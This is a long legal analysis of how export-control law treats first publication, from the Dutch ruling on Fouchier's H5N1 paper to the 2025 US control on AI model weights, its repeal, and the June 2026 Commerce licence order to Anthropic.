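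The Dutch government did have legal power over publication, under EU Regulation 428/2009, the predecessor of today's dual-use regulation. Enemark (2017) sets out the argument in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*. The regulation's list included highly pathogenic H5 viruses and the technology for producing them, and sending that technology electronically outside the EU was an export. Fouchier therefore needed a licence to send the manuscript to *Science*, and faced up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000 if he sent it without one. No European government had applied export controls to a scientific paper in this way before. *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015) reports that many Dutch officials wanted to block the paper and had no other legal means of even assessing it.

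The demand came only after *Science* had passed an earlier version of the manuscript to American officials in October 2011. The Dutch could therefore no longer keep the findings inside the EU, but they could still try to prevent their publication. Choosing a European journal would not have solved Fouchier's problem either, because readers outside the EU could also have read the paper online.

Fouchier at first said he did not need a licence, then applied for one under protest. The government granted it on 27 April 2012 (Medical Xpress, *Dutch okays mutant bird flu study's publication*, 2012), and *Science* published the paper in June.

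### The 2013 ruling and the appeal

The medical centre still wanted a court to rule that the licence requirement was unlawful. It relied on the regulation's exemptions for technology in the public domain and for basic scientific research. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of Noord-Holland rejected both arguments. It held that courts should interpret the exemptions narrowly because the regulation existed to prevent proliferation.

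Fouchier argued that the public-domain exemption applied because his methods were well known. According to Enemark, the court answered that the study went further by selecting and describing the genetic changes that let the virus spread among mammals. The court took *Science*'s willingness to publish the paper as a sign that the findings were new.

Under this reasoning, the public-domain exemption would not protect the first publisher. Journals publish papers for their novelty, so a paper worth publishing would almost never be in the public domain when its author submits it. The author would have to rely entirely on the exemption for basic research.

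The court interpreted that exemption narrowly too. It described making the virus airborne as "a practical goal" and held that researchers may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic. Otherwise, it reasoned, states could not meet their duty under a 2004 United Nations Security Council resolution to prevent the spread of biological weapons. The holding on who decides is sensible, since export controls would have little effect if researchers could exempt themselves. The reasoning about a practical goal is doubtful, because nearly every experiment has one at the laboratory bench. The test in the regulation is what the work is "primarily directed towards", and Fouchier said that he wanted to understand how flu adapts to mammals.

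Fouchier told CIDRAP News that hundreds of papers a year on the listed pathogens would now need permits. His own planned work on H7N9, another strain, would not need one because that strain was not on the list. Andrew Pekosz, an American virologist, objected that export licences were meant for tangible things that clearly appear on a list. Limiting licences in that way may be good policy, but the regulation expressly covered technology sent by email.

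The Court of Appeal in Amsterdam ended the case in 2015, on 18 June according to Enemark and on 15 July according to Arms Control Law. It annulled the 2013 ruling on a procedural ground. Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, so he had suffered no damage and no longer had a legal interest in the dispute. The court did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the paper had needed a licence.

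The Dutch government nevertheless regarded the outcome as a vindication. This overstated the result, since the only judgment that had accepted its interpretation no longer stood. In practice, though, the outcome does favour the government, because a researcher who applies for a licence and receives one cannot challenge the requirement afterwards, and one who publishes without applying risks prison. The safest way to test the rule is to apply and be refused, but few authors would want a refusal.

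Enemark objects that the regulation let officials choose only between refusing a licence and allowing full publication. He proposes a permit for "targeted export", under which an author could send the complete findings to named researchers who need them. The equivalent for weights would be release to approved users, but the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model suggests such an arrangement may not last long.

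### The State Department's 2015 proposal

While the Dutch appeal was pending, the US government tried to settle the same question for military information. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), a proposed rule of 3 June, would have replaced the ITAR's list of channels, such as newsstands and libraries, with a general definition of the public domain. The definition would have covered any information available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and its examples included public websites.

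A second paragraph would have reversed most of this. Technical data released without approval from the State Department, the Pentagon's security review office, the relevant contracting authority or another official authorized to give it would not have been in the public domain, even if the government had not funded the work. The results of fundamental research would have remained exempt.

The proposal was more lenient toward people who repeated the information. They would have broken the rules only if they knew that nobody had approved the original release. A website could therefore have hosted a file lawfully until the State Department wrote to say that its release had not been approved, and would have committed an offence if it continued to distribute the file after that.

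Export Law Blog objected that the approval requirement was an exception that "eats up the entire definition". Companies also disputed the department's claim that the requirement was "not new". They had a good argument, because the existing rules require approval for only one channel, public release in any form, and the clauses on bookshops and libraries contain no such requirement. In 1984 the department had also deleted a footnote that made publishers responsible for obtaining approval. The department answered in 2015 that the ITAR already required permission to release technical data, including in a book or at a conference. If that is correct, the exemption does little for a first publisher, who still needs an official's approval before making information public.

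The department never adopted this part of the proposal. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2016) changed the definition of export but left the definition of public domain to a separate rule. It also postponed a clause that would have defined putting technical data on a public network as an export. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.34*, checked in February 2026, still has the old list, so the disagreement about what that list requires has not changed since 2015.

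### How the four laws treat the first publisher

The EAR and the EU regulation use nearly the same words to exempt published material that "has been made available" without restrictions on passing it on. On a strict reading, neither exempts a first upload, because the file is not available to anyone until the upload is complete. The Dutch district court in effect adopted this reading.

American practice under the EAR has been the opposite. Guidance in the 2011 edition of the regulations also exempted technology that became public through the transaction itself. One of its examples was a researcher sending a paper to a foreign journal, which is what Fouchier wanted to do. The University of Nevada, Reno likewise advises that anyone may make EAR information public unless, for example, a confidentiality agreement forbids it. The two regimes thus differ mostly because of how officials and judges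 have interpreted the words, and either interpretation could change without an amendment.

| Law | Someone who publishes first | Someone who passes on a public copy |
|---|---|---|
| EAR | Needs no licence, apart from the carve-outs for encryption and gun files | The same |
| ITAR | Needs approval, in the State Department's view; the listed channels leave room to argue otherwise | Probably needs no approval, but may be at risk after a warning that the release was unauthorised |
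| EU dual-use regulation | Needs a licence for listed technology, on the reasoning of the annulled 2013 ruling; no higher court has decided | Needs no licence |
| Atomic Energy Act | May not publish restricted data with reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help a foreign nation | The same until the government declassifies the data, though the harm is harder to show |

### A developer about to upload new weights

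Suppose a developer has trained a general-purpose language model and is about to post the weights for anonymous download under a permissive licence. Nobody outside the company has a copy.

If the developer is American, the EAR exemption covers the upload even though the model is new, unless BIS adds a carve-out.

A developer in Rotterdam does not need a licence either, but for a different reason, which is that the November 2025 edition of the EU list has no entry for general-purpose models. If the EU added one, the public-domain exemption might not help. Under the district court's reasoning, new weights are not in the public domain because they are new, and a company that trains a model to sell or use could not rely on the basic-research exemption because it has a practical aim. The company might try to publish inside the EU first, by giving the weights on a memory stick to anyone in the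 Netherlands who asked, and then argue that they were already public when it put them online. A court that interprets exemptions narrowly would probably see this as evasion, though the wording gives it no obvious basis for ruling that way.

The ITAR would matter only for a military model. In the State Department's view, the developer would need approval before posting the weights, and the weights would remain controlled if posted without it. The University of Washington's more permissive reading covers only information "already published", so it would not help someone posting weights for the first time.

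An ordinary model's weights are not data about weapon design, but a model that has learned enough physics might be able to describe a hydrogen bomb correctly, even if every document in its training data was public. The government could then repeat its 1979 argument under the Atomic Energy Act, that combining public facts can produce something secret. The developer could answer that nobody can read a description in the weights file, and that the model produces one only when a user asks for it. No court has ruled on this. The offence under the Act also requires reason to believe that the data will harm the United States or help a foreign nation, so a developer that had tested its model for weapons knowledge and found some would be in a worse legal position than one that had never tested.

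## The 2025 US control on model weights and its exclusion for published models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the Commerce Department's control list on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and removed them on 19 November 2026. The entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of the largest models, but only while they were unpublished. Published weights needed no licence, however capable the model was, and publishing a stronger model could also remove some closed models from control. Two days before exporters had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so in practice nobody had to get a licence under it.

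### What the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, which mostly dealt with exports of AI chips. The entry covered a model's "parameters", meaning every value it learns in training, if the training took 10^26 operations or more. An operation is one calculation, such as a multiplication. Performing that many would take very roughly three months on 30,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip at the time. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and curating the training data did not.

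BIS used training compute as a proxy for capability because models with the same architecture generally perform better when trained with more of it. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models trained with less compute were already on servers around the world and available from foreign developers, whereas government experts expected the next generation to make dangerous activities much easier. BIS accepted that better measures might appear. The proxy is less reliable when a developer trains a small model on a much larger model's answers, because the small model's total might leave out most of the computation behind its abilities.

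BIS was mainly worried about theft and diversion. It warned that a terrorist group with the weights "could potentially gain permanent access" to everything the model can do. The rule therefore required a licence for every foreign destination, including Canada and Britain. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient was headquartered outside 18 listed allies and partners.

Companies from those 18 places could often use a standing permission called License Exception AIA instead. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, the list included Japan, Germany and Taiwan but not Poland, Israel or India. The recipient's headquarters mattered more than the location of its servers. A Japanese company could have kept an American model's weights in its own data centre in Brazil without a licence, but a Brazilian company would have needed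 a licence to keep them in Japan. The exception did not cover storing weights in China.

For security, the exception also required the company holding the weights to store them on devices that no other organisation used, limit how fast data could leave through any interface, and vet the people with access to the data centre.

The rule let American and allied companies' permanent employees of any nationality work with the weights, so a laboratory in California didn't need a licence for an Indian engineer on its permanent staff. BIS also put no new restrictions on access to models through an API.

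### Weights made outside the United States

The entry also applied to some weights that had never been in the United States. BIS used a foreign direct product rule, which brings a foreign item under American jurisdiction because controlled American technology helped to produce it. If a developer abroad trained a closed model above the threshold on advanced chips subject to the EAR, the weights became subject to the EAR too. BIS considered it impossible to train a model of that size without advanced chips and related equipment, and found that those used by many foreign developers were made directly with American technology.

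Suppose a French company trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips in Norway, and no published model came close to it. The company would have needed an American licence to send the weights to an Indian partner, even though neither company was American. It could have sent them to a Japanese partner under the exception. The control would have stopped applying if the company had published the weights, but not if it had fine-tuned the model on uncontrolled chips.

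BIS would have found it hard to detect one foreign company passing model weights to another. It could put more pressure on American cloud providers, which rent out computing power for training. In its guidance, the agency told them to be wary of helping to train a controlled model for a customer headquartered outside the allied list. It also told them to ask whether the customer planned to export the model, since a provider that didn't ask risked aiding a violation.

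### How the exclusions worked

Note 1 to the entry excluded the weights of any "published" model, as section 734.7 defines the term. This added little to existing law, because published technology and software are already outside the EAR, as National Law Review explains.

Note 2 also excluded any closed model trained with fewer than *N* operations, where *N* is the number needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, according to a combination of widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained from scratch therefore needed a licence only if its training took at least 10^26 operations and at least *N*.

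Suppose the most advanced published model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and nobody could have matched it with fewer. *N* is then 2 × 10^26. A closed model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations needs no licence, although it is above the basic threshold, but one that took 3 × 10^26 does. If another developer then publishes a stronger model that nobody could match with fewer than 4 × 10^26 operations, the second closed model no longer needs a licence. The developer of the published model can be from any country, so a release by a Chinese company could have removed the American licence requirement for an American company's closed weights.

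Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes *N* as the minimum number of operations needed to match the published model's performance, which could be fewer than that model itself took. On that reading, *N* could fall as training methods improved. If developers learned to match the published model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the closed model that took 1.5 × 10^26 would need a licence after all. That reading would prevent a developer from raising the threshold for everyone by wasting compute on a mediocre open model. But it could mean that an older closed model needed a licence even though it was weaker than one anyone could download. BIS wanted the control to exclude closed models less powerful than the best open one, and comparing operations only approximates that.

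An exporter could decide for itself whether its model was below *N*, using guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS to decide. General benchmarks would have been a poor guide for specialised models. A closed model for designing proteins might have been trained with fewer than *N* operations and still contained far more knowledge of dangerous biology than any published model.

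### Models built on published weights

Note 1 also excluded the unpublished weights a company produces by fine-tuning a published model, as long as the extra training stayed below an allowance. The introduction to the rule gives this allowance as 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of *N*, whichever is higher. National Law Review and Perkins Coie give the first figure as 2.5 × 10^25, which is exactly a quarter of the basic threshold and seems more likely to be what was intended.

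The difference would have affected few models. Suppose a company takes a published model with *N* = 8 × 10^25 and privately trains it for another 2.2 × 10^25 operations. The total is 1.02 × 10^26, just over the basic threshold. The company needs a licence if the allowance is 2 × 10^25, but not if it is 2.5 × 10^25. Once *N* passes 10^26, the 25 per cent figure is higher than either number, so the discrepancy no longer matters.

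Law firms also disagreed about what the 25 per cent was a share of. Perkins Coie took it as a share of the total training operations, and National Law Review as a share of those used to train the most advanced open model. The introduction to the rule ties it to the number in Note 2, *N*, and the table uses that reading.

The table assumes that *N* is 2 × 10^26, so the allowance is 5 × 10^25.

| Model | Training operations | Licence needed? | Reason |
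|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, trained from scratch | 0.8 × 10^26 | No | Below the basic threshold |
| Closed, trained from scratch | 1.5 × 10^26 | No | Below *N* |
| Closed, trained from scratch | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Above both lines |
| Published | 3 × 10^26 | No | Publication is enough at any size |
| Private version of the best published model | 2 × 10^26 plus 0.4 × 10^26 | No | Extra training is within the allowance |
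| Private version of the best published model | 2 × 10^26 plus 0.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Extra training exceeds the allowance, and the total exceeds *N* |
| Private version of a smaller published model | 0.5 × 10^26 plus 1 × 10^26 | No | Extra training exceeds the allowance, but the total is below *N* |

The company in the second-last case could have avoided the licence requirement simply by publishing its version. It would then have been free to send the weights to anyone, including a recipient for whom BIS would have refused a licence.

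### The NTIA report and BIS's reasons

In October 2023, more than a year before the control was issued, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult the public on models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, published its report on 30 July 2024. The agency looked for what it called marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to the risk from closed models and from older technology such as search engines. If a chatbot repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library, for example, publishing its weights adds little risk.

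The NTIA did not find enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out restricting them later. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. BIS cited the NTIA's report six months later and promised to monitor the risks. The NTIA's findings describe the models of mid-2024 and are now mainly of historical interest.

BIS gave several reasons for leaving open weights out of the January 2025 control. It knew of no open-weight model that had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS and its partner agencies also judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because they had been trained with less compute and partly because developers of closed models had private methods for getting more from the same compute. BIS also thought open weights had large benefits because they let small research groups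 study safety and defences against cyberattacks, small companies build products such as translation applications, and governments test the models themselves.

The first of these reasons weakens the last. If no open model had yet reached 10^26 operations, all the benefits BIS described came from smaller models, which the entry did not control. Translation companies could have kept using their existing models even if the rule had covered open weights above the threshold. BIS could answer that safety researchers would soon need access to larger models, but those future benefits have to be weighed against future risks. BIS left room to reconsider by saying that its judgement held "for now".

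### Did the exclusion empty the control?

BIS's case for controlling closed weights applies at least as well to open ones. BIS argued that people with the weights can more easily remove a model's safeguards, and that one diverted copy could spread around the world. Publication lets anyone download a copy immediately. It seems backwards to refuse a developer a licence to send weights to one company in India while letting it offer them to every company in the world.

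The moving threshold strengthens this criticism. National Law Review observes that the threshold let the scale "float upwards" with published models. If open models had caught up with the best closed ones, *N* would have risen until the entry controlled almost nothing. An open release could also have removed closed models from control without any decision by BIS, since the threshold depended on what developers anywhere chose to publish.

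The exclusion makes more sense if the rule was meant to protect secrets. The companies with the most capable models had spent huge sums on training and kept the weights private because their business depended on it. Few would have published the weights to avoid an export licence, but they might have stored copies in badly secured data centres abroad, a risk the rule's security conditions addressed. The floating threshold also fits this purpose, because there is little reason to steal a closed model if a better one is free.

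In January 2025, the exclusion did not remove any models from the control, because no open model exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations. It would have mattered more as open models grew, depending on how far they were from the best closed models. But the rule was designed to prevent theft and would do little about developers who chose to publish, so anyone who thought publication was the greater danger needed a different rule.

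The text also left unclear whether a leaked file counted as published under section 734.7. If it did, a thief who posted a leading company's weights could have raised *N* and removed the control on other closed models that were no stronger. BIS probably did not intend this. The security conditions in AGORA's copy end with a clause protecting "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code", which suggests that BIS was thinking of deliberate releases. But section 734.7 does not include the word "intentional", and BIS never had to decide the question.

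### From non-enforcement to repeal

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, according to a summary by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime and promised a formal notice.

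The formal repeal took another eighteen months. A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so ECCN 4E091 remained in the regulations. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves the risk of not complying. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the press release was itself a "rule" under the law that lets Congress review new regulations.

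In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration left the choice between open and closed release to developers but called on the government to encourage open models. It argued that start-ups and researchers needed open models, and that American ones could become a standard for business and research worldwide. It also proposed better access to computing power for academics and small companies. Its proposals on export controls covered chips and chipmaking equipment, and it did not propose licences for publishing weights.

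BIS then tried to replace the Diffusion Rule. On 26 February 2026 it sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). It withdrew the rule about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). According to the regulatory agenda, BIS had planned to rescind only "portions" of the 2025 changes.

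The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed the entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, as a minor part of a rule about something else. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release of 15 November, covers the use of American chips by Chinese companies and others through data centres in third countries, and does not mention model weights. Morrison Foerster found the repeal in the rule itself, which took effect on 19 November. BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. It is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so details could still change.

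### Open models in Congress and the White House

Members of Congress have proposed measures that would affect open models much more than ECCN 4E091 did. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban US imports of AI technology from China and exports of it to China. Its broad import ban might have made it illegal for an American to download an open Chinese model.

In September 2025 Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to put any model trained with more than 10^26 operations through a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying it. The bill treats releasing a system as deployment, so it seems intended to cover open weights as well as hosted models. This is nearly the opposite of the Diffusion Rule, which used the same threshold but stopped applying once a developer published the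 weights. Neither bill had become law by October 2026.

The White House took a more permissive approach in the voluntary review of advanced models that it finalised in the summer of 2026. It did not plan to publish the framework, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that, according to a leak, the review does not cover open-weight models. Tech Brew suggests that the administration may want more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. If the leak is accurate, a developer that keeps its weights private may face more government scrutiny before launch than one that publishes them.

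### The status of weights in December 2026

No entry on the Commerce list now names model weights, and published weights are outside the EAR, as they were before 2025. Part 734 of the regulations on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website still lists published material as "not subject to the EAR", and none of the changes that Morrison Foerster describes in the November rule affects that exclusion.

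The status of closed weights has changed more. They are now ordinarily EAR99 items, which are not on the control list, though the weights of a model built for a listed military or nuclear purpose might fall under an entry on it. The list alone does not stop an American company from sending a general-purpose model's weights to an ordinary commercial customer in China, but separate rules on particular customers and uses still apply. Under the 2025 rule, BIS would normally have refused a licence for that transfer if the model was above the threshold.

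Most foreign closed weights are probably no longer under US jurisdiction. The foreign direct product rule for weights applied only to items in ECCN 4E091, so it no longer covers anything. The French company in the earlier example could now send its model from Norway to India without US authorization, unless the file contained enough controlled US content to bring it under the EAR anyway.

Few companies are likely to send their best closed weights to China, because they want to keep them secret from competitors. If one tried, the Commerce Department could still stop the transfer by writing to the company to require a licence.

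## The June 2026 order to Anthropic and what such an order could do to an open release

In June 2026 BIS was not enforcing any control on model weights, but it could still require a licence by letter. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic such a letter, requiring it to get permission before any foreign person used two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both were closed models that customers used over the internet. The order lasted eighteen days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful. A similar letter could probably delay an American developer's open release, mainly because few companies would risk prosecution to test its legality. It would have almost no effect on weights that are already online or that a foreign developer publishes.

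### The order and its withdrawal

The letter followed a report that a safeguard could be bypassed. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), it reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and covered foreign nationals everywhere, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

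Commerce withdrew the order in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's foreign staff use the model again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of future models, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. The government therefore kept some influence over later launches after lifting the licence requirement. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few approved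 partners. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

### The legal basis

BIS uses an "is informed" letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, and BIS does not have to amend its public rules first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a broader public rule. The June letter was unusual because it named no customer and covered every foreigner.

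Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that Commerce cited, and neither fits the order well.

The first, section 744.22 of the EAR, deals with exports that may serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Commerce applied it to all foreign nationals, so even a Canadian programmer needed permission. Commerce also did not explain in its letter which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

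The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817, is the Export Control Reform Act's section on emerging technology. It requires the government to identify new technologies that are essential to national security and lets Commerce control them, including through interim controls while it works out permanent ones. The identification process is supposed to include public comment and to consider whether other countries are developing the same technology and whether a control would keep it from spreading. A letter sent to one company without warning skips the public comment, unless Commerce can point to an earlier identification that covers the models.

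ECCN 4E091 was still formally on the control list, but it would not have helped Commerce, because it put no new restrictions on access through an API.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

To treat a customer's use of a hosted model as an export, Commerce has to show that the developer released technology to the customer. Harvard Law Review calls that claim a considerable stretch. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology has not been revealed. Fable's users never see its weights, architecture or source code.

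Commerce could reply that a customer can extract the model's abilities through distillation, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this to object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from a compiled program to something like its source code. A simpler answer is that distillation produces a different model with different weights, so even a successful distiller has not received the original.

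Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that the models' answers are the export. An answer could be technology if it contained what someone needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This theory would support a control on particular answers, but it less easily justifies cutting off a foreign student who wants help with an essay. The letter also imposed its requirement on the two models, not on any category of answer.

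In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. Rozenshtein reads this as a sign that the House thought existing law did not cover such access.

### Section 734.7 and the Legion lawsuit

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic had a "plausible out" under section 734.7, the exemption for published material, because the models were so widely available. This is the weaker objection, because many people could use Fable but nobody could download it, so the model itself was not available to the public. Individual answers that users are free to repost come closer to meeting the exemption's wording, but the letter did not target those.

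These arguments nearly reached a judge when Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion had lost access to Fable. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's developers included Canadians working from Canada. Legion argued that Commerce was wrong to equate use of a hosted model with a release of technology. It also claimed protection for "informational materials", which the Berman Amendment shields from sanctions. The difficulty with that claim is that Commerce acted under a different statute.

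Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a temporary block, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Anthropic did not join the suit. Legion dropped its claims after Commerce withdrew the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. *Legion Legaltech v. United States* therefore ended without a ruling, and Commerce could send the same letter to another company and make the same arguments again.

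### An American developer before upload

Suppose an American company plans to post a new model's weights on Friday, but on Wednesday it receives a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person may have them.

The government would have a stronger position against an open release than it had against Anthropic. An open release hands over the weights themselves, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit for export control, so the government would not need to argue that the controls also cover a model's answers or remote access to it. Section 744.22 also fits an open release better, because Anthropic could at least try to block users connected to Chinese or Russian intelligence, while a developer that posts a file for anonymous download cannot.

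The company's main defence is the publication exemption. BIS's end-use controls apply to items subject to the EAR, and a letter cannot amend section 734.7. On Wednesday the weights are still unpublished and therefore subject to the EAR, so the company cannot email them to a partner in Toronto without a licence. The dispute is over Friday's upload, because BIS could argue that, on the strict reading of section 734.7, the exemption does not cover a first upload.

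The company has the better argument. It could cite the 2011 guidance, which took the opposite view. It could also point out that BIS wrote a special definition of export for posting encryption software online, which BIS would hardly have needed if its ordinary rules already required permission for an upload.

A company might not go ahead with a release even if it has the better legal argument. A wilful violation can mean up to twenty years in prison. The company could sue first, but the Export Control Reform Act limits the usual grounds for challenging BIS in court. A judge asked for an emergency ruling might prefer to keep the file offline in the meantime, as the Fifth Circuit did with gun files in 2016. Most companies would probably hold the release and negotiate, as Anthropic did.

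BIS could use the delay to exclude weights from the exemption in section 734.7, which would remove the company's best argument. It could do this quickly, as the chip rule of November 2026 took effect two months before the deadline for comments on it.

Applying for a licence might not preserve the open release either. If BIS approved only some recipients, the company would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights, as Just Security points out, and the release would no longer be open. To keep it open, the company would need a licence to send the weights to everybody, which amounts to official permission to publish.

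The letter binds only the company that receives it, so an American tester who already had a copy of the weights could post them without violating it. BIS could treat the posting as evasion if the company had arranged it, and could also send letters to the testers if it knew who they were.

All of this assumes that BIS hears about the model in time. A developer that posts the weights on launch day gives officials no warning, unless it has promised to consult the government beforehand, as Anthropic now has.

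### The same developer after upload

If the letter arrives on the following Monday, the weights are already published and outside the EAR, so BIS has no item on which to impose a licence requirement. Anthropic could comply in June because it still held the only copies its customers used, but a company cannot switch off weights it has published.

If the company had received the letter on Wednesday and posted the file anyway, BIS could try to punish it for the upload. BIS could also argue that an unlawful upload does not make a file public, though section 734.7 does not require the release to have been authorised. Even if BIS won, the penalty would fall on the company, and the file would keep circulating.

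BIS could still control anything the company had not published. It could require a licence for the next model, a private version fine-tuned for a foreign ministry, or unpublished training methods that an engineer wanted to explain to a foreign customer.

### A foreign developer

BIS has much less power over foreign developers. Since the repeal of ECCN 4E091, weights trained abroad are generally outside American jurisdiction, even if the developer used American chips. A letter to Moonshot in Beijing about its own weights would have no clear legal basis, and the company would have little reason to obey it.

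The weights may still pass through the United States, because many foreign developers post them on Hugging Face. Goods and software inside the country are normally subject to the EAR wherever they came from, but the publication exemption applies there too if anyone can already download the file for free. BIS would therefore seem unable to order the website to stop sending the file abroad. Stopping Americans from downloading it would be a control on imports, and the EAR are the wrong law for that. A Harvard Law Review essay mentions a 2019 executive order on foreign information technology that was designed for imports, but discusses it only as a possible basis for the order to Anthropic.

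Foreign competition also limits what a letter to an American developer could achieve. According to Uren, Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, people could download something similar from China within months, even if a top American model were kept closed.

### American moves against Chinese developers since July 2026

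The administration has mostly accused Chinese developers of misusing American technology to make their models. In July, days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the company had built a platform to distill American models on a large scale. According to Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*, he also alleged that the company had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and was using more computing power in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table".

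How much distillation contributed to K3 is disputed. Moonshot told Chinese media that its gains came from changes to the model's architecture. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, although OpenAI has reason to complain about the practice. In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its models that it linked to suspected distillation campaigns, and blamed Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, among others. That figure may indicate how hard developers tried to copy Claude, but it doesn't measure how much of any model's ability came from distillation.

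Some officials also suggested export controls on Chinese open models themselves, which Tech Policy Press says prompted an industry campaign against the idea. The government then acted on other fronts:

- On 19 October it sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of trade secrets about Google's AI technology. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) notes that this was the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act against Chinese entities.
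- On 19 November BIS's rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect. In guidance of 1 December, BIS told some data-centre operators already serving covered customers that they need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).
- In late November BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six others to the Entity List over the risk that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had happened.

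There is no sign that BIS had listed Moonshot by 3 December. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, had also avoided listing. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reported in June that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek's listing in 2025, but that the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

### What listing a developer would do to its weights

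The Entity List restricts what a listed company can receive. The Megaspeed entries, for example, require a licence "for all items subject to the EAR", and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. If BIS listed Moonshot on the same terms, American suppliers could no longer freely send it chips, software or technical information.

The listing would not apply to an American who downloads Kimi K3 from Moonshot, because she would be receiving something from the company, not sending it anything. She could run the model, fine-tune it and publish her version. She might need a licence to email Moonshot an unpublished fix for its code, because she would be sending technology or software to a listed company. She would not need one to post the fix on a public website, even if Moonshot's engineers read it there.

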